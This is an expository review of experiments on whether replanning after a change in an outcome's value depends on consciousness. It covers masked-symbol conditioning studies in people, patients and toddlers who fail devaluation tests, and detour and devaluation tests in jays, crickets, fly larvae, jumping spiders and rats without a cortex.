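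The main doubt is about the check on awareness, which was made before and after the learning task but not during it. People had to tell two masked symbols apart, and in the final test they scored 48 per cent, no better than guessing. Someone who glimpsed the symbol on 26 per cent of the learning trials and guessed on the rest would score 0.26 + 0.74 × 0.5 = 0.63, which is the reported figure. That many glimpses should also have raised scores in the awareness test, so they are not an obvious explanation, but the experiment can't exclude them.

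Skora, Yeomans and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*, tried to obtain the effect in two experiments. The first used masked symbols and money, as the original had. In the second, a flickering pattern shown to one eye kept the image shown to the other eye out of awareness, which allowed the cue, action and reward to overlap in time. The reward was pleasant in itself, instead of money. People did not learn in either experiment.

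A failure to find learning can mean that there was none or that the experiment was too small to detect it. Skora and colleagues distinguished the two with a Bayes factor:

B = p(data | learning) ÷ p(data | no learning)

By convention, a Bayes factor above 3 is evidence of learning, one below a third is evidence of no learning, and anything in between is inconclusive. Researchers have to specify the size of effect they expect, so a Bayes factor can be evidence against a large effect without ruling out a small one.

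Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2023), in *Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning*, then repeated the 2008 design as a registered replication, in which a journal reviews the methods before researchers collect data. They planned a second experiment with better awareness checks in case the first succeeded, but it did not. FORRT's replication database lists the attempt as failed in its entry *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, and quotes the study's conclusion: "evidence for absence of unconscious learning".

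People might learn which symbol is bad without managing to act on it. Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2022), in *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning*, looked for such hidden learning in the heart, which normally slows more after a loss that signals a mistake than after a win. After every trial, people said whether the symbol had been symmetrical and whether they had any confidence in that answer, even a hunch. A correct answer given with any confidence counted as awareness. On the remaining trials, the 27 people in the analysis chose no better than chance (B = 0.27), and their hearts did not slow noticeably more after losses than after wins. One beat after the feedback, the interval between beats was less than a millisecond longer for losses, compared with about 23 milliseconds longer when people were aware of the symbol.

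People's choices did not show reliable learning in the trials with awareness (B = 0.95), which weakens the comparison. These trials were few and came at unpredictable moments. A fairer comparison would let people see the symbols clearly for long enough to learn what they meant.

Reber, Samimizad and Mormann (2018), in *Cue discriminability predicts instrumental conditioning*, showed 29 people pictures of objects at four levels of visibility, adding random visual noise to make some harder to recognise. They fitted a line, y = ax + b, where x is how well a person could identify the pictures and y is how well that person learned from them. The constant b is the learning expected from someone who can't identify the pictures at all. A value above zero would have been evidence of unconscious learning, but they found none.

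Some results are positive. Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, flashed an arrow for a hundredth of a second and then masked it. If the arrow pointed one way, accepting a gamble would win money, and if it pointed the other way, accepting would lose money. In a later test, 21 people could not tell the arrows apart, but by the end of the gambling task they had been accepting the gamble about 65 per cent of the time after the winning arrow and 40 per cent after the losing one. In a second experiment, a shape on the other side of the screen drew attention away just before the arrow appeared, and participants showed no learning.

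Mastropasqua and Turatto concluded that this learning requires attention but not awareness. They acknowledged that drawing attention away might have made the mask more effective, which would also explain the second result. As in the 2008 experiment, they tested visibility separately rather than on every learning trial. Overall, the evidence favours the view that people do not learn to act on masked cues. However, the trial-by-trial check counts a correct hunch about the symbol as awareness, and some researchers would attribute such a hunch to unconscious perception.

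### Acting on symbols learned in plain view

Awareness might be necessary for learning what a cue means but not for using that knowledge afterwards. Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024) tested this possibility in *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*. People pressed the space bar to approach a symbol or did nothing to avoid it. Approaching one symbol and avoiding the other always won a token, and the opposite choices always lost one. People completed 70 trials with the symbols in plain view, then 70 with the same symbols masked. Another condition used a different pair of symbols, masked from the start.

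Someone who presses on most trials will approach the winning symbol often without knowing anything about it. To correct for this, Skora and colleagues measured how well people discriminated between the symbols:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the proportion of times the person approached the winning symbol, F is the proportion of times they approached the losing one, and z converts each proportion into the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A person who approaches the winning symbol 84 per cent of the time and the losing symbol 16 per cent of the time has a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2. A person who approaches both equally often has a d′ of zero, however often that is.

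When the symbols were clearly visible, average d′ was 2.90, which corresponds to approaching the winning symbol about 93 per cent of the time and the losing one about 7 per cent. When the same symbols were masked, average d′ fell to −0.26, which was not reliably different from zero. The Bayes factor was 0.08, so the data were about 12 times more likely if people had no ability to use the masked symbols than if they had a substantial one. With symbols that people never saw, d′ during learning was 0.03 (Bayes factor 0.06).

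These analyses included 23 and 25 people, and neither excludes a very small effect. Skora and colleagues calculated that their conclusion about the previously visible symbols holds for expected effects of about 0.45 and above. Mastropasqua and Turatto reported an effect of 0.45, at the lower edge of that range.

People's choices also followed a pattern when they couldn't see the symbol. After a masked learning phase, if a choice had just won a token, they repeated it about 60 per cent of the time, whichever symbol came next. They could see the win, so they used it, although it was no guide to the next trial. A deliberate strategy like this could hide a weak unconscious influence. Pessiglione and colleagues had suspected their own participants of using a similar strategy, and thought it might explain why they learned so imperfectly.

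### Changing what a hidden symbol is worth

None of these experiments changed the value of an outcome. *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception* (Höhmann, Jocham and Skora, 2025), from the University of Düsseldorf, comes closest to a masked replanning test. It adapted the slips-of-action task. Earlier versions only devalued outcomes, so a tired or confused person who kept pressing could seem to be acting from habit. This version also made some worthless outcomes valuable, so people had to start responding to symbols they had learned to ignore.

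People first learned four symbols, each of which offered either a Solero or a Cornetto ice cream. They pressed a key to take the ice cream and did nothing to pass. For one pair of symbols, taking a Solero earned a point and taking a Cornetto lost one. For the other pair, the values were reversed. After 400 trials, people responded correctly about 98 or 99 per cent of the time.

The experimenters then mixed all four symbols together and announced that, for example, only Soleros would now earn points. People had to keep taking the Solero symbol that had always been worth taking and start taking the one they had learned to pass on. They also had to stop taking one of the two Cornetto symbols and continue to pass on the other. In the next block, the values switched. People had 600 milliseconds to respond and received no feedback.

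Everyone took the test twice, once with the symbols in plain view and once with them masked. The masked symbols were pale grey on white and appeared for about 150 milliseconds on average. The experimenters had set the duration for each person at the point where that person began to say they were guessing. They excluded the 19 per cent of masked trials on which people were aware of the symbol, as well as 18 people who were aware too often. Of the 100 participants, 75 remained in the analysis.

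Höhmann and colleagues report how often people responded correctly. Since every response was either taking or passing, their figures also show how often people took the ice cream:

| Symbol in training | Symbol in the test | Taken in plain view | Taken when masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth taking | Still worth taking | 86 per cent | 46 per cent |
| Worth taking | Now loses a point | 33 per cent | 44 per cent |
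| Loses a point | Still loses a point | 14 per cent | 44 per cent |
| Loses a point | Now worth taking | 54 per cent | 44 per cent |

When the stimuli were in plain view, people replanned to a large extent. They took ice creams that had lost value far less often (33 per cent compared with 86) and ones that had gained value far more often (54 per cent compared with 14). Habit also affected their choices. Among the symbols worth taking in the test, people took the one they were used to taking 32 percentage points more often than the one they had learned to ignore. Among the symbols that lost them a point, the difference was about 20 percentage points.

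When the symbols were masked, both effects disappeared. People took all four kinds of ice cream at nearly the same rate, which was a little less than half the time because they tended to pass when unsure. Höhmann and colleagues compared responses to familiar and revalued symbols that called for the same action. The Bayes factors were 0.27 for taking and 0.19 for passing, and both count against an influence of habit. People also didn't adjust to the new values, as they would have if a hidden process had been replanning.

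### What masking hides

These results fit the prediction by Birch and colleagues that people cannot adjust rapidly to a change in value when they are not conscious of the relevant stimulus. But they give little support to replanning as a marker, because the masked symbols also failed to trigger responses that people had practised about 100 times for each symbol. If the experiment showed that replanning requires consciousness, it would also show that habits do, and a rat that pressed a lever from habit would provide as much evidence of consciousness as a rat that replanned. To show a special link between replanning and awareness, an experiment would need masked cues that still triggered habits but no longer supported replanning.

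A person in the ice cream task has to identify the symbol, remember which ice cream it offers, recall what that ice cream is now worth, and press or pass. Masking interferes with the first step. The person knows which ice cream earns points, because the experimenter has just announced it on the screen, but does not know which symbol has appeared. An unconscious planner would fail in the same situation, even if its ability to plan were intact.

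The mask may also have weakened the signal so much that neither conscious nor unconscious processes could use it. Höhmann and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they argue that people have learned simpler associations from masked stimuli, such as links between the meanings of words. They add that nearly everyone in their experiment occasionally glimpsed a symbol, so the signal can't have been far below the level needed for awareness. This makes a complete loss of the signal unlikely. Recordings of brain activity could help settle this by showing whether the brain still distinguished the four symbols.

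People can also be aware of a cue without being aware of what they have learned about it. Höhmann and colleagues cite work on two patients whose brain damage had left them unable to form new conscious memories. The patients could see the objects in front of them and gradually learned the right response to each, but they could not describe the task. Höhmann and colleagues also mention an experiment in which people learned to choose rewarded items they could see clearly, although they did not know which features predicted the reward. Habits can therefore operate without conscious knowledge of the rule, even if they need a visible cue.

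A better test of replanning would keep the symbols visible but hide the change in which ice cream earns points. After the same training, the experimenter could flash a masked picture of the newly valuable ice cream and then show the symbols clearly. If people started taking the right ice creams while saying they didn't know which was valuable, they would have replanned without awareness of the new goal. If they failed to switch but the symbols still triggered their habits, the experiment would show the contrast between habit and replanning that the Düsseldorf study lacks.

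### Hidden instructions, goals and rules

Tal and Mudrik's *No Evidence for Unconscious Initiation and Following of Arithmetic Rules* comes fairly close to such a test, although it uses sums instead of rewards. In 2012, François Ric and Dominique Muller had reported that people could follow an instruction they did not see. They flashed a masked word telling people either to add two digits or merely to represent them, followed by masked digits such as 2 and 3. People then responded more easily to a visible 5, but only if the masked word had been "add". If this finding was correct, people could read an unseen instruction, retain it for about a second and change how they processed the digits.

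Tal and Mudrik repeated the experiment with three times as many trials per person and stricter checks on what people saw. They had to test 269 people to get 126 who met their criteria, partly because 74 performed above chance in at least one of two later visibility tests. The effect did not appear in this experiment or in a second one that followed the original more closely. The study is good evidence that a hidden instruction does not easily redirect what people do. But the digits were hidden too, so the study shares some of the difficulty of the ice cream task.

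Masked signals can affect control in more limited ways. Skora, Scott and Jocham discuss experiments in which a masked stop signal slowed people's responses or prevented them. They suggest that a masked signal may be able to block a response that is already under way, but not to select one of several actions. Those experiments also included visible stop signals, which may have prepared people to react to the masked ones. Tal and Mudrik note that masked symbols have also made people switch tasks, typically after people had seen the same symbols clearly or when a visible instruction followed. Replanning requires selecting a new action, so these findings are suggestive but are not examples of it.

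Some social psychologists have argued that a whole goal can operate outside awareness. Ran Hassin, John Bargh and Leora Zimerman reported in 2009 that people who had seen words about achievement in a puzzle were more flexible in a card-sorting task. They adapted better than others when the sorting rule changed without warning, although they did not report being more motivated. Whereas the masking studies hid stimuli, people in this experiment saw the words, the cards and the feedback but did not notice the puzzle's influence on what they were trying to do.

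If the effect is real, people can pursue a goal flexibly without being aware of it. But card sorting gives feedback after each choice, so a person can find the new rule by trial and error. In 2013, Christine Harris and colleagues also failed twice to replicate related findings that words about achievement improve performance. They used tasks other than card sorting, so these failures do not directly refute the 2009 result, but they do make it a weak basis for claims about unconscious goals.

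Keiji Ota, Lucie Charles and Haggard provide a more robust example. In their game, people chose when to act while a computer opponent tried to predict their choices. In some blocks the opponent exploited a preference for acting early or late, and in others it exploited patterns such as alternating between the two. People became less predictable in the ways the opponent punished, without awareness of the constraint it had placed on them. They were less successful when the opponent exploited their tendency to repeat a choice after a win and change it after a loss.

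The people in this game saw every win and loss, so their choices could shift gradually as some timings stopped producing wins. A model-free agent could do the same. Ota and colleagues therefore show that people can adapt intelligently to a rule they could not state, but not that people can work out a new choice before receiving any feedback on it. Their result is still a reason not to treat all flexible behaviour as conscious.

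### Conscious people who do not adjust

Healthy adults usually pass a devaluation test, and experimenters find it hard to train them to fail. Several other groups fail much more often, and their failures differ in ways that affect how we should interpret tests on animals.

In the clearest case, Balleine and his collaborators tested people with schizophrenia and healthy people. Participants tilted a virtual vending machine one way for one snack and the other way for another, then watched a video of cockroaches crawling over one of the snacks. When they returned to the machine, which no longer delivered snacks, healthy participants favoured the action that had earned the other snack. Participants with schizophrenia showed little preference, although they could say which action had earned which snack.

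People can therefore report knowledge that does not control their actions, even though report and the control of action are both parts of access consciousness. A replanning test measures only the control of action, so used alone it would miss knowledge that these people could put into words. An animal might have similar knowledge but no means of reporting it.

In 2011, Claire Gillan and colleagues gave people with obsessive-compulsive disorder a slips-of-action task. The patients learned the correct responses from feedback as well as healthy people did, but they kept responding for outcomes that had lost their value more often than healthy people did. They also knew less about which response led to which outcome, so some of their slips may have come from gaps in their knowledge.

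Very young children may fail this kind of test because the ability is still developing. In a 2008 study by Ulrike Klossek and colleagues, including Dickinson, children between one and four years old touched pictures on a screen to play short video clips. The experimenters then showed one clip repeatedly until the children tired of it. In a test without clips, the older children preferred the picture that had played the other clip. Those under about two touched both at similar rates.

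The youngest children may not have learned which picture played which clip, or may have been unable to use that knowledge when choosing. Either way, hardly anyone would conclude that they had no experiences. A rule that counted only creatures that replan as conscious would include Adams and Dickinson's rats but exclude many toddlers.

Brain damage can remove this ability in adults. In 2017, Justin Reber and colleagues reported on people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes that helps represent how much things are worth. Participants learned two actions that earned different foods, then ate their fill of one food. Healthy people switched to the action that earned the other food, but people with the damage were much less likely to, although they could still see the choices and talk about them. This area was therefore necessary for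 adjusting the choice, but not for being conscious.

Even healthy people can fail when time is short. In the Düsseldorf experiment, people took the newly valuable ice creams only 54 per cent of the time, though the symbols were in plain view. Scores varied so widely that many people must have taken them almost always and many others hardly ever. Those who hardly ever took them were no less conscious than the others, had read the new values minutes earlier, and were competing for shopping vouchers. With about half a second to respond, they may have had time to recognise the symbol but not to work out what it was now worth.

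### People who cannot act

All these people could at least press a key or touch a screen, but some people with severe brain injuries are awake and do not respond to requests. In 2022, Michele Farisco and colleagues, including Pennartz, considered how the six indicators of consciousness might apply to such patients. Someone who cannot move will show no goal-directed behaviour whether or not they are conscious, so doctors have to look for evidence elsewhere, above all in brain activity.

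Brain scans have shown that some of these patients can follow commands even though they do not visibly respond. In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues asked a woman diagnosed as vegetative to imagine playing tennis and, at other times, walking through the rooms of her home. Her brain activity changed with the request much as it does in healthy people. In later work, another patient used the two kinds of imagery to answer yes-or-no questions. In a 2024 study at several hospitals, Yelena Bodien and colleagues tested 241 people who showed no visible response to commands. Brain scans or electrical recordings showed that 60 of them could follow the commands.

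These patients followed an instruction, which is not the same as replanning, but the method could in principle be used to test replanning. A patient might learn that imagining tennis plays one piece of music and imagining the house plays another, then hear one piece until they tired of it. If they then switched to imagining the other activity or place while no music was playing, they would have passed a devaluation test without moving. Failure to switch would not rule out consciousness, since the patient might have failed for any of the reasons that apply to people who can press keys, or because they had fallen asleep or could not keep up the effort.

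### False positives and false negatives

It is easy to find people who fail to replan but are undoubtedly conscious. Some do not know what outcomes their actions produce, some know but do not use the knowledge, some have too little time, and some cannot act at all. The share of conscious subjects who pass therefore depends on who takes the test and how. An estimate based on healthy students, like the 80 per cent in the earlier example, would be too high for toddlers or people with frontal damage, and there is no particular reason to expect it to hold for another species. If the true share is lower, a failure is weaker evidence that consciousness is absent.

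Failure to replan is mainly evidence of an impaired ability to use an outcome's value in choosing, even if an experimenter has ruled out forgetting, time pressure and trouble moving. People with ventromedial prefrontal damage lack much of that ability and are still conscious.

There is less evidence on false positives. No experiment described here shows people choosing a new action, before any feedback on it, because of a change in value or contingency that they were unaware of. This supports the link between replanning and awareness, which would be seriously weakened if such cases were common. The support is only modest, because the masking experiments hid the cue and removed habits as well, and the experiments on hidden goals and rules let people learn from feedback. The most important case, in which people see the cue but the change in value is hidden, remains largely untested.

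Even a clear negative result from that experiment would have the same limit as the evidence from blindsight. It would show what happens in a conscious brain to information that doesn't reach awareness, and a brain without experience might plan differently.

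## Replanning in other animals

Studying replanning in other animals is another way to examine its link to consciousness, because their brains differ so much in size and structure. If an animal with a tiny brain replans, either consciousness is more widespread than many people assume or replanning does not require it.

Before drawing either conclusion, we need to know what the animal did. In the lever experiments, the rat had earned the devalued food by its own action. Other experiments devalue what a signal predicts. For example, an animal may learn that a smell goes with water, which it gets whatever it does. The experimenter then lets it drink its fill and tests whether it still approaches the smell. In this kind of test, which uses Pavlovian conditioning, the animal can change its response without knowing what any action achieves. In experiments on detours and future planning, the animal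 has to choose a route or store something before it can benefit, but often nothing changes in value.

In 2019, Pennartz and colleagues wrote that evidence of goal-directed behaviour in the strict sense came mainly from rodents, marmosets and people. They added that detailed knowledge of their indicators of consciousness was often lacking for amphibians, reptiles, cephalopods (octopuses and their relatives) and insects. The table compares some of the best-known experiments on animals other than rodents and marmosets.

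| Animal | Type of test | Change | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrub-jay | Devaluation of an action | The bird eats its fill of one of two foods it has hidden | Experimenters empty the caches first | It searches mainly for the other food |
| Scrub-jay | Future planning | The bird is full of one food when hiding and of the other when recovering | Other birds are full of the same food both times | It comes to hide the food it will want later |
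| Cricket | Devaluation of a signal | The cricket drinks its fill of water | Drinking does not alter its inborn preferences for smells | It ignores the smell after short training but not after long |
| Honeybee | Devaluation of a signal | Sugar comes with bitter quinine | Bad taste lowers the value, not a full stomach | It responds less to the smell |
| Adult fruit fly | Devaluation of a signal | The fly has its fill of sugar or water | Separate tests with each reward | It responds less to the smell |
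| Fly larva | Signal, with reward present | The test dish already contains the reward | A different reward of equal value | It stops searching for what it already has |
| *Portia* spider | Detour | Prey goes out of sight | One trial each, with no training | It usually takes the path that leads to the prey |

### Scrub-jays and ravens

Scrub-jays hide food and return for it later. In 1999, Nicola Clayton and Dickinson used this behavior in a devaluation test. The birds hid peanuts in one place and dog kibble in another. The experimenters then fed them one of the foods until they had had enough. When the birds returned, they searched mainly where they had hidden the other food. The caches were empty by then, so the birds could not smell the food or learn from finding it.

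As in the lever experiments, the jay had to combine what it knew about two places with a recent change in its appetite. But it might simply have felt drawn to a place it associated with peanuts, as a rat in a maze may be drawn to cues.

Another of their experiments makes this less likely. The jays hid both foods in each of two trays, then recovered the peanuts from one tray and the kibble from the other. Later, a bird that was full of kibble tended to search the tray that still held peanuts. Simple attraction would have led it to the other tray, where it had eaten peanuts more recently. The jays seem to have known what was left in each tray. An experimenter would have to change the contingency to show that they also understood what searching achieves, for example by making food appear only if the bird stayed away.

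In 2007, Sérgio Correia, Dickinson and Clayton tested whether jays could provide for a need they did not yet have. A jay that is full of one food normally prefers to hide another. In this experiment, some jays were full of one food when they hid their stores and full of the other when they came back. After experiencing this, they began to favour hiding the food they were full of at the time, which was the one they would want later.

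This is good evidence that a jay's choice does not depend only on its present appetite, but weaker evidence of replanning, because the birds changed their choices after experiencing the consequences. Recovering a food that tasted good might have strengthened the tendency to hide that food. Simple strengthening usually works poorly when the reward comes long after the act, but the sight of the tray could have reminded the bird of hiding the food there.

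Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, also discuss ravens, which chose tools or tokens they would need later for a task they would never have met in the wild. They argue that reinforcement learning alone cannot explain all such behaviour in the crow family, but acknowledge that the experiments have critics. One critic, Johan Lind, showed in 2018 that a simulated learner could make similar choices without looking ahead. The learner picked the tool because the tool had acquired value by leading to food during training.

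Even if the ravens do plan, they might do so without any experience of the imagined future. Birch and colleagues suggest timing an animal's mental rehearsal. People take about as long to imagine crossing a room as to cross it, and a similar match in a bird would suggest something close to human imagination. The researchers also suggest testing whether an animal remembers how it learned something, such as by sight or by smell. They think such a memory would suggest conscious recall but not prove it.

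New Caledonian crows can bend wire into hooks to get food without being trained step by step. Pennartz and colleagues take this to suggest that the birds represent a goal, but it does not test whether they replan when the goal changes. To test that, an experimenter would need to devalue the food after a crow had learned which tool reached it, then see whether the crow still made that tool.

### Crickets that stop responding to a smell

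Crickets provide the closest insect parallel to the effect of long training on rats. Mizunami, Hirohata and colleagues (2019), in *Development of behavioural automaticity by extended Pavlovian training in an insect*, trained crickets to associate a smell with water and then let them drink until they stopped. After short training, the crickets no longer preferred the smell, but after long training they still did.

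Mizunami (2021) describes the procedure in *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets?* The experimenter kept a cricket without water for three days, then held a scented piece of filter paper near its antennae for three seconds and touched a drop of water to its mouth. Short training consisted of four such pairings, five minutes apart, and long training repeated this on three consecutive days. In the test, the cricket could explore two covered containers, one with the trained smell and one with a comparison smell, and the experimenter measured how long it spent at each.

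Control experiments found no sign that being full of water made the crickets too sluggish to explore or dulled their sense of smell. *Appetitive and aversive social learning* adds that drinking did not change untrained crickets' preferences between smells, which makes a general effect on smell unlikely.

The spacing of the training also mattered. Crickets that had all 12 pairings in one day, or six on each of two days, still adjusted at least partly after drinking, so the number of pairings alone cannot explain why crickets trained over three days kept responding.

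Mizunami and colleagues traced the difference to octopamine, a chemical messenger in insect brains. When given before the test, a drug that blocks octopamine receptors abolished the response after short training but not after long training. In their model, a smell activates two pathways. One leads directly towards the response, and the other runs through octopamine neurons that represent the value of water. After short training, the cricket responds only if both pathways are active, and drinking makes the second inactive. After long training, the direct pathway is strong enough to produce the response alone. Mizunami cautions that the model is conceptual and still has to be tested with recordings from the cricket brain.

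Crickets' responses after long training only partly resemble habits in mammals. After short training, crickets respond only in the lighting conditions in which they were trained, but this restriction disappears after long training. Mizunami notes that mammals trained for a long time on an action differ in this respect. He also knows of no other animal in which long Pavlovian training removes sensitivity to devaluation.

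The 2019 paper describes the early response as goal-driven, but the cricket never had to do anything to get its water, so the experiment cannot show that it knows what an action brings about. Water was also the only reward, so thirst might simply switch on the cricket's response to the smell, without the cricket having to think of water at all.

Results from other insects have the same limit. Mizunami reports that honeybees responded less to a smell associated with sugar after experimenters paired the sugar with quinine, and that adult fruit flies responded less to smells associated with sugar or water after they had their fill of it. These responses depended on the reward's current value. But even Dickinson and Balleine accept that a signal's attraction can change without the animal consciously feeling the reward's new value, so their argument from felt value gives no reason to conclude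 that the insects had experiences.

### Fly larvae that search only for a gain

A fruit fly larva has about 10,000 neurons. In *Outcome expectations drive learned behaviour in larval Drosophila*, Gerber and Hendel (2006) found that larvae act on the memory of a smell only if doing so is likely to improve their situation. Larvae trained to associate a smell with sugar crawled towards the smell on a dish without sugar, but not on a dish with as much sugar as in training.

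The rule can be written as

expected gain = remembered reward − present reward

The larva searches if the expected gain, which is the value of the sugar it remembers minus the value of the sugar present, is greater than zero. Suppose it remembers sugar worth 5. On a plain dish, the expected gain is 5 − 0 = 5, so it searches. On a dish with sugar worth 5 or more, the gain is zero or negative, so it stays put. Later experiments confirmed that searching depends on how the two amounts compare, not on the absolute concentration of sugar.

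The larva's memory and sense of smell remain intact on the sugary dish. *Associative Learning of Stimuli Paired and Unpaired With Reinforcement* pools five experiments in which some larvae had received sugar together with a smell and others had received the two separately. On a plain dish, the first group liked the smell more than the second. On a sugary dish, both groups liked it equally, at a level between those two, as though their training had made no difference.

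Schleyer, Miura and colleagues found in *Learning the specific quality of taste reinforcement in larval Drosophila* that larvae remember more than a single number for each smell, though a single number would be enough for this. The researchers used sugar and aspartic acid, an amino acid, in amounts the larvae found equally rewarding. Larvae trained with sugar stopped searching on a dish containing sugar, but on a dish containing aspartic acid, their search remained about 68 per cent intact. They seem to have been searching partly for any reward and partly for sugar specifically.

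Punishments gave an even clearer result. Larvae trained with quinine moved away from the associated smell if the dish contained quinine, but not if it contained an equally unpleasant amount of salt. Larvae trained with salt moved away if the dish contained salt, but not if it contained quinine. A model-free agent that only remembered how bad each smell had been could not make this distinction.

Even so, the larva does less than a rat in an extinction test. The larva is surrounded by sugar while it chooses, so the taste can suppress its search directly, whereas the rat has to rely on memory. Schleyer and colleagues also propose that a simple arrangement, a separate memory trace for each taste, would explain the larva's specific memories. Each trace could then drive its own search, and the matching taste could switch that search off.

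*Maggot learning and Synapsin function* similarly describes the comparison as a circuit that produces the search only when memory indicates a better place than the current one. Gerber and Hendel conclude that representing an expected outcome, which seems a sophisticated mental process, may be a basic feature of behaviour control. That makes it harder to treat the ability by itself as a sign of consciousness.

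### Spiders that choose a route in advance

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that mainly hunt other spiders. In the 1990s, Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson let *Portia* look from a raised position at two routes, only one of which led to prey. The spiders usually took the correct route, even when they first had to walk away from the prey and even when they could no longer see it on the way.

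Cross and Jackson (2016), in *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators*, tested 15 species of *Portia* and related spiders. Each spider began on a tower, from which it could see a box with prey and a box without. Both boxes were too far away to leap to, and the platform stood in water, which these spiders avoid. To reach the prey, the spider had to climb down and find the start of the correct walkway, sometimes after passing the wrong one. All 15 species chose the correct walkway significantly more often than the other.

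*Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) reviews an experiment in which 251 of 266 spiders (about 94 per cent) chose correctly. One display held lures made from dead spiders, and the other held pieces of leaf of similar size. The experimenters decided at random which side would hold the lures. They emptied both displays once the spider had left the top of the tower, so it could not be guided by the sight of prey. Each spider was tested once and had never seen the apparatus before.

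The spiders also judge whether a detour is necessary. In *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary*, Cross and Jackson (2019) sometimes provided a causeway that led straight to the lures. Spiders that had seen prey tended to take the causeway when there was one and the detour when there was not. Those that had seen only leaves never took the detour.

These results meet several requirements of a strong test. The spider makes its first choice without practice, and nothing visible at the time shows which option is correct. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* argues that the spider must be holding a plan of action in working memory, because it keeps going after losing sight of its goal. If so, there is also some reason to think the spider meets Nieder's preferred indicator.

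But in these detour experiments, the prey never lost its value and no learned path began to lead somewhere else, so the spider made a plan but never had to revise it. It might also need to remember very little. *Scene analysis in the natural environment* describes how *Portia* looks repeatedly at different parts of the scene before climbing down. Perhaps it visually traces the unbroken path back from the prey, notes where the path meets the ground, and heads there. This would be an impressive inborn skill, but it would not require comparing the expected results of several actions.

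In other experiments, *Portia* viewed a group of prey, lost sight of it during a detour and then saw it again. The spiders often behaved differently if the number had changed, which suggests that they remembered something about the goal as well as where to walk. A devaluation test could go further by letting a spider eat its fill of one kind of prey, or learn that it was distasteful, and then showing it that kind at the end of one path and another kind at the end of the other.

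Cross and Jackson regard the spider's detours as genuine cognition based on representation, meaning that something in its brain stands in for the absent prey or path. Cross and colleagues stress that an innate ability can still be flexible. Anyone who accepts this can reasonably call the spider a planner, but needs a further argument to conclude that it has experiences.

Other experiments measure abilities related to replanning in crustaceans, reptiles and cephalopods. According to Birch, Schnell and Clayton, hermit crabs and iguanas weigh one benefit or harm against another, much as rats tolerate a colder chamber for sweeter sugar water. Such a trade-off does not show that the animal can apply a new value to an old action. Pauline Billard and colleagues reported in 2020 that cuttlefish ate fewer crabs during the day when they could rely on getting their preferred shrimp at night. The cuttlefish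 learned this over many days, so their behaviour may reflect gradual adjustment.

### Rats without a cortex

In people, consciousness seems to depend heavily on the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Insects and spiders have no cortex, so researchers who think consciousness requires one can dismiss these animals' detours and searches as unconscious. Rats are a harder case, because they keep a surprising amount of their behaviour after experimenters remove the cortex.

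The philosopher Derek Shiller (2022) reviewed this work, most of it from the 1960s to the 1980s, in *What might decorticate rats tell us about the distribution of consciousness?* He reports that decorticate rats can still find their way using landmarks, interact with other rats, solve simple problems and quickly learn to avoid a source of electric shocks. But they have trouble controlling their tongue and jaws, stop hoarding food and care less well for their young. They also have difficulty with some complex tasks and cannot reason abstractly about locations. Shiller says he is not an expert on brain lesions and treats the results with some caution because they surprise him.

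Pennartz and colleagues give more weight to what the rats lose. Without a cortex, animals can still feed, move their eyes and turn towards things, but rats perform poorly on complex spatial tasks and easily become trapped on platforms and in alleys. This fits the theory that the cortex helps an animal survey its situation. A trapped rat may no longer grasp how the space around it is laid out, though it could lose that ability and still have experiences.

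Rats without a cortex can still learn to avoid shocks and find their way by landmarks. Anyone who holds that consciousness requires a cortex must therefore accept that these abilities are poor markers of consciousness. If the abilities do show consciousness, then the cortex is not necessary for it.

Replanning might not have this problem. Damage to the prelimbic cortex alone makes a rat insensitive to devaluation, so we might expect a rat with no cortex to fail the lever test. Replanning would then depend on the cortex, which many researchers associate with consciousness, while simpler learning would not. That would make replanning a better marker than learning to avoid shocks, at least for people who accept that connection.

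However, removing the whole cortex can have milder effects than damaging part of it. Adam Shriver raised this difficulty in response to Shiller, noting that damage to certain cortical regions impairs mammals' behavioural responses to pain. In reply, Shiller mentioned a suggestion by the neuroscientist Björn Merker. Losing the visual cortex on one side causes problems, and further damage to the opposite side of the midbrain can partly relieve them, apparently by restoring a balance between the two. Perhaps a damaged cortex similarly interferes with midbrain circuits that would work better without it. We therefore cannot predict from the prelimbic lesions how a rat with no cortex would respond to devaluation, and none of the surviving abilities that Shiller lists settles the question.

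Merker argues that the midbrain is the basis of consciousness and that the cortex mainly adds to its contents. In 2007 he pointed to children born with almost no cortex who still smile, show preferences and respond to people around them. Shiller thinks most experts disagree with Merker, and he believes severe damage to the human cortex destroys all signs of awareness.

Shiller considers several other possibilities. Consciousness may depend on the cortex in people and on the midbrain in rats, people may have a separate midbrain consciousness that they cannot report, or rats may not be conscious at all. If either of the first two is true, or if Merker is right, we should expect many other vertebrates to be conscious, since fish and reptiles also have a midbrain. If rats are not conscious, consciousness may be limited to primates. He concludes that the experiments make it less likely that consciousness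 is common to mammals but rare in other animals.

### When a tiny brain passes

If an insect passed a proper devaluation test with two actions and two rewards, some researchers would take this as evidence that insects are conscious, while others would conclude that the test is too easy.

The first response has many supporters. *Comparative animal consciousness* (Irwin, Chittka and colleagues, 2023) describes a growing but not unanimous view that all vertebrates, many arthropods (the group that includes insects, spiders and crabs) and cephalopods are conscious. On this view, consciousness evolved separately in arthropods and vertebrates more than half a billion years ago. In 2016, Andrew Barron and Colin Klein built on Merker's work to argue that parts of the insect brain, like the vertebrate midbrain, combine information about the animal's body, needs and surroundings. If that is enough for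 experience, having a small brain does not rule out consciousness.

Supporters can also ask why the same behaviour should count as evidence in a rat but not in a bee. Someone who gives the evidence less weight only after learning that an insect has passed the test may be prejudiced against insects. Cross and colleagues make a similar point about intelligence, which people tend to associate with large brains.

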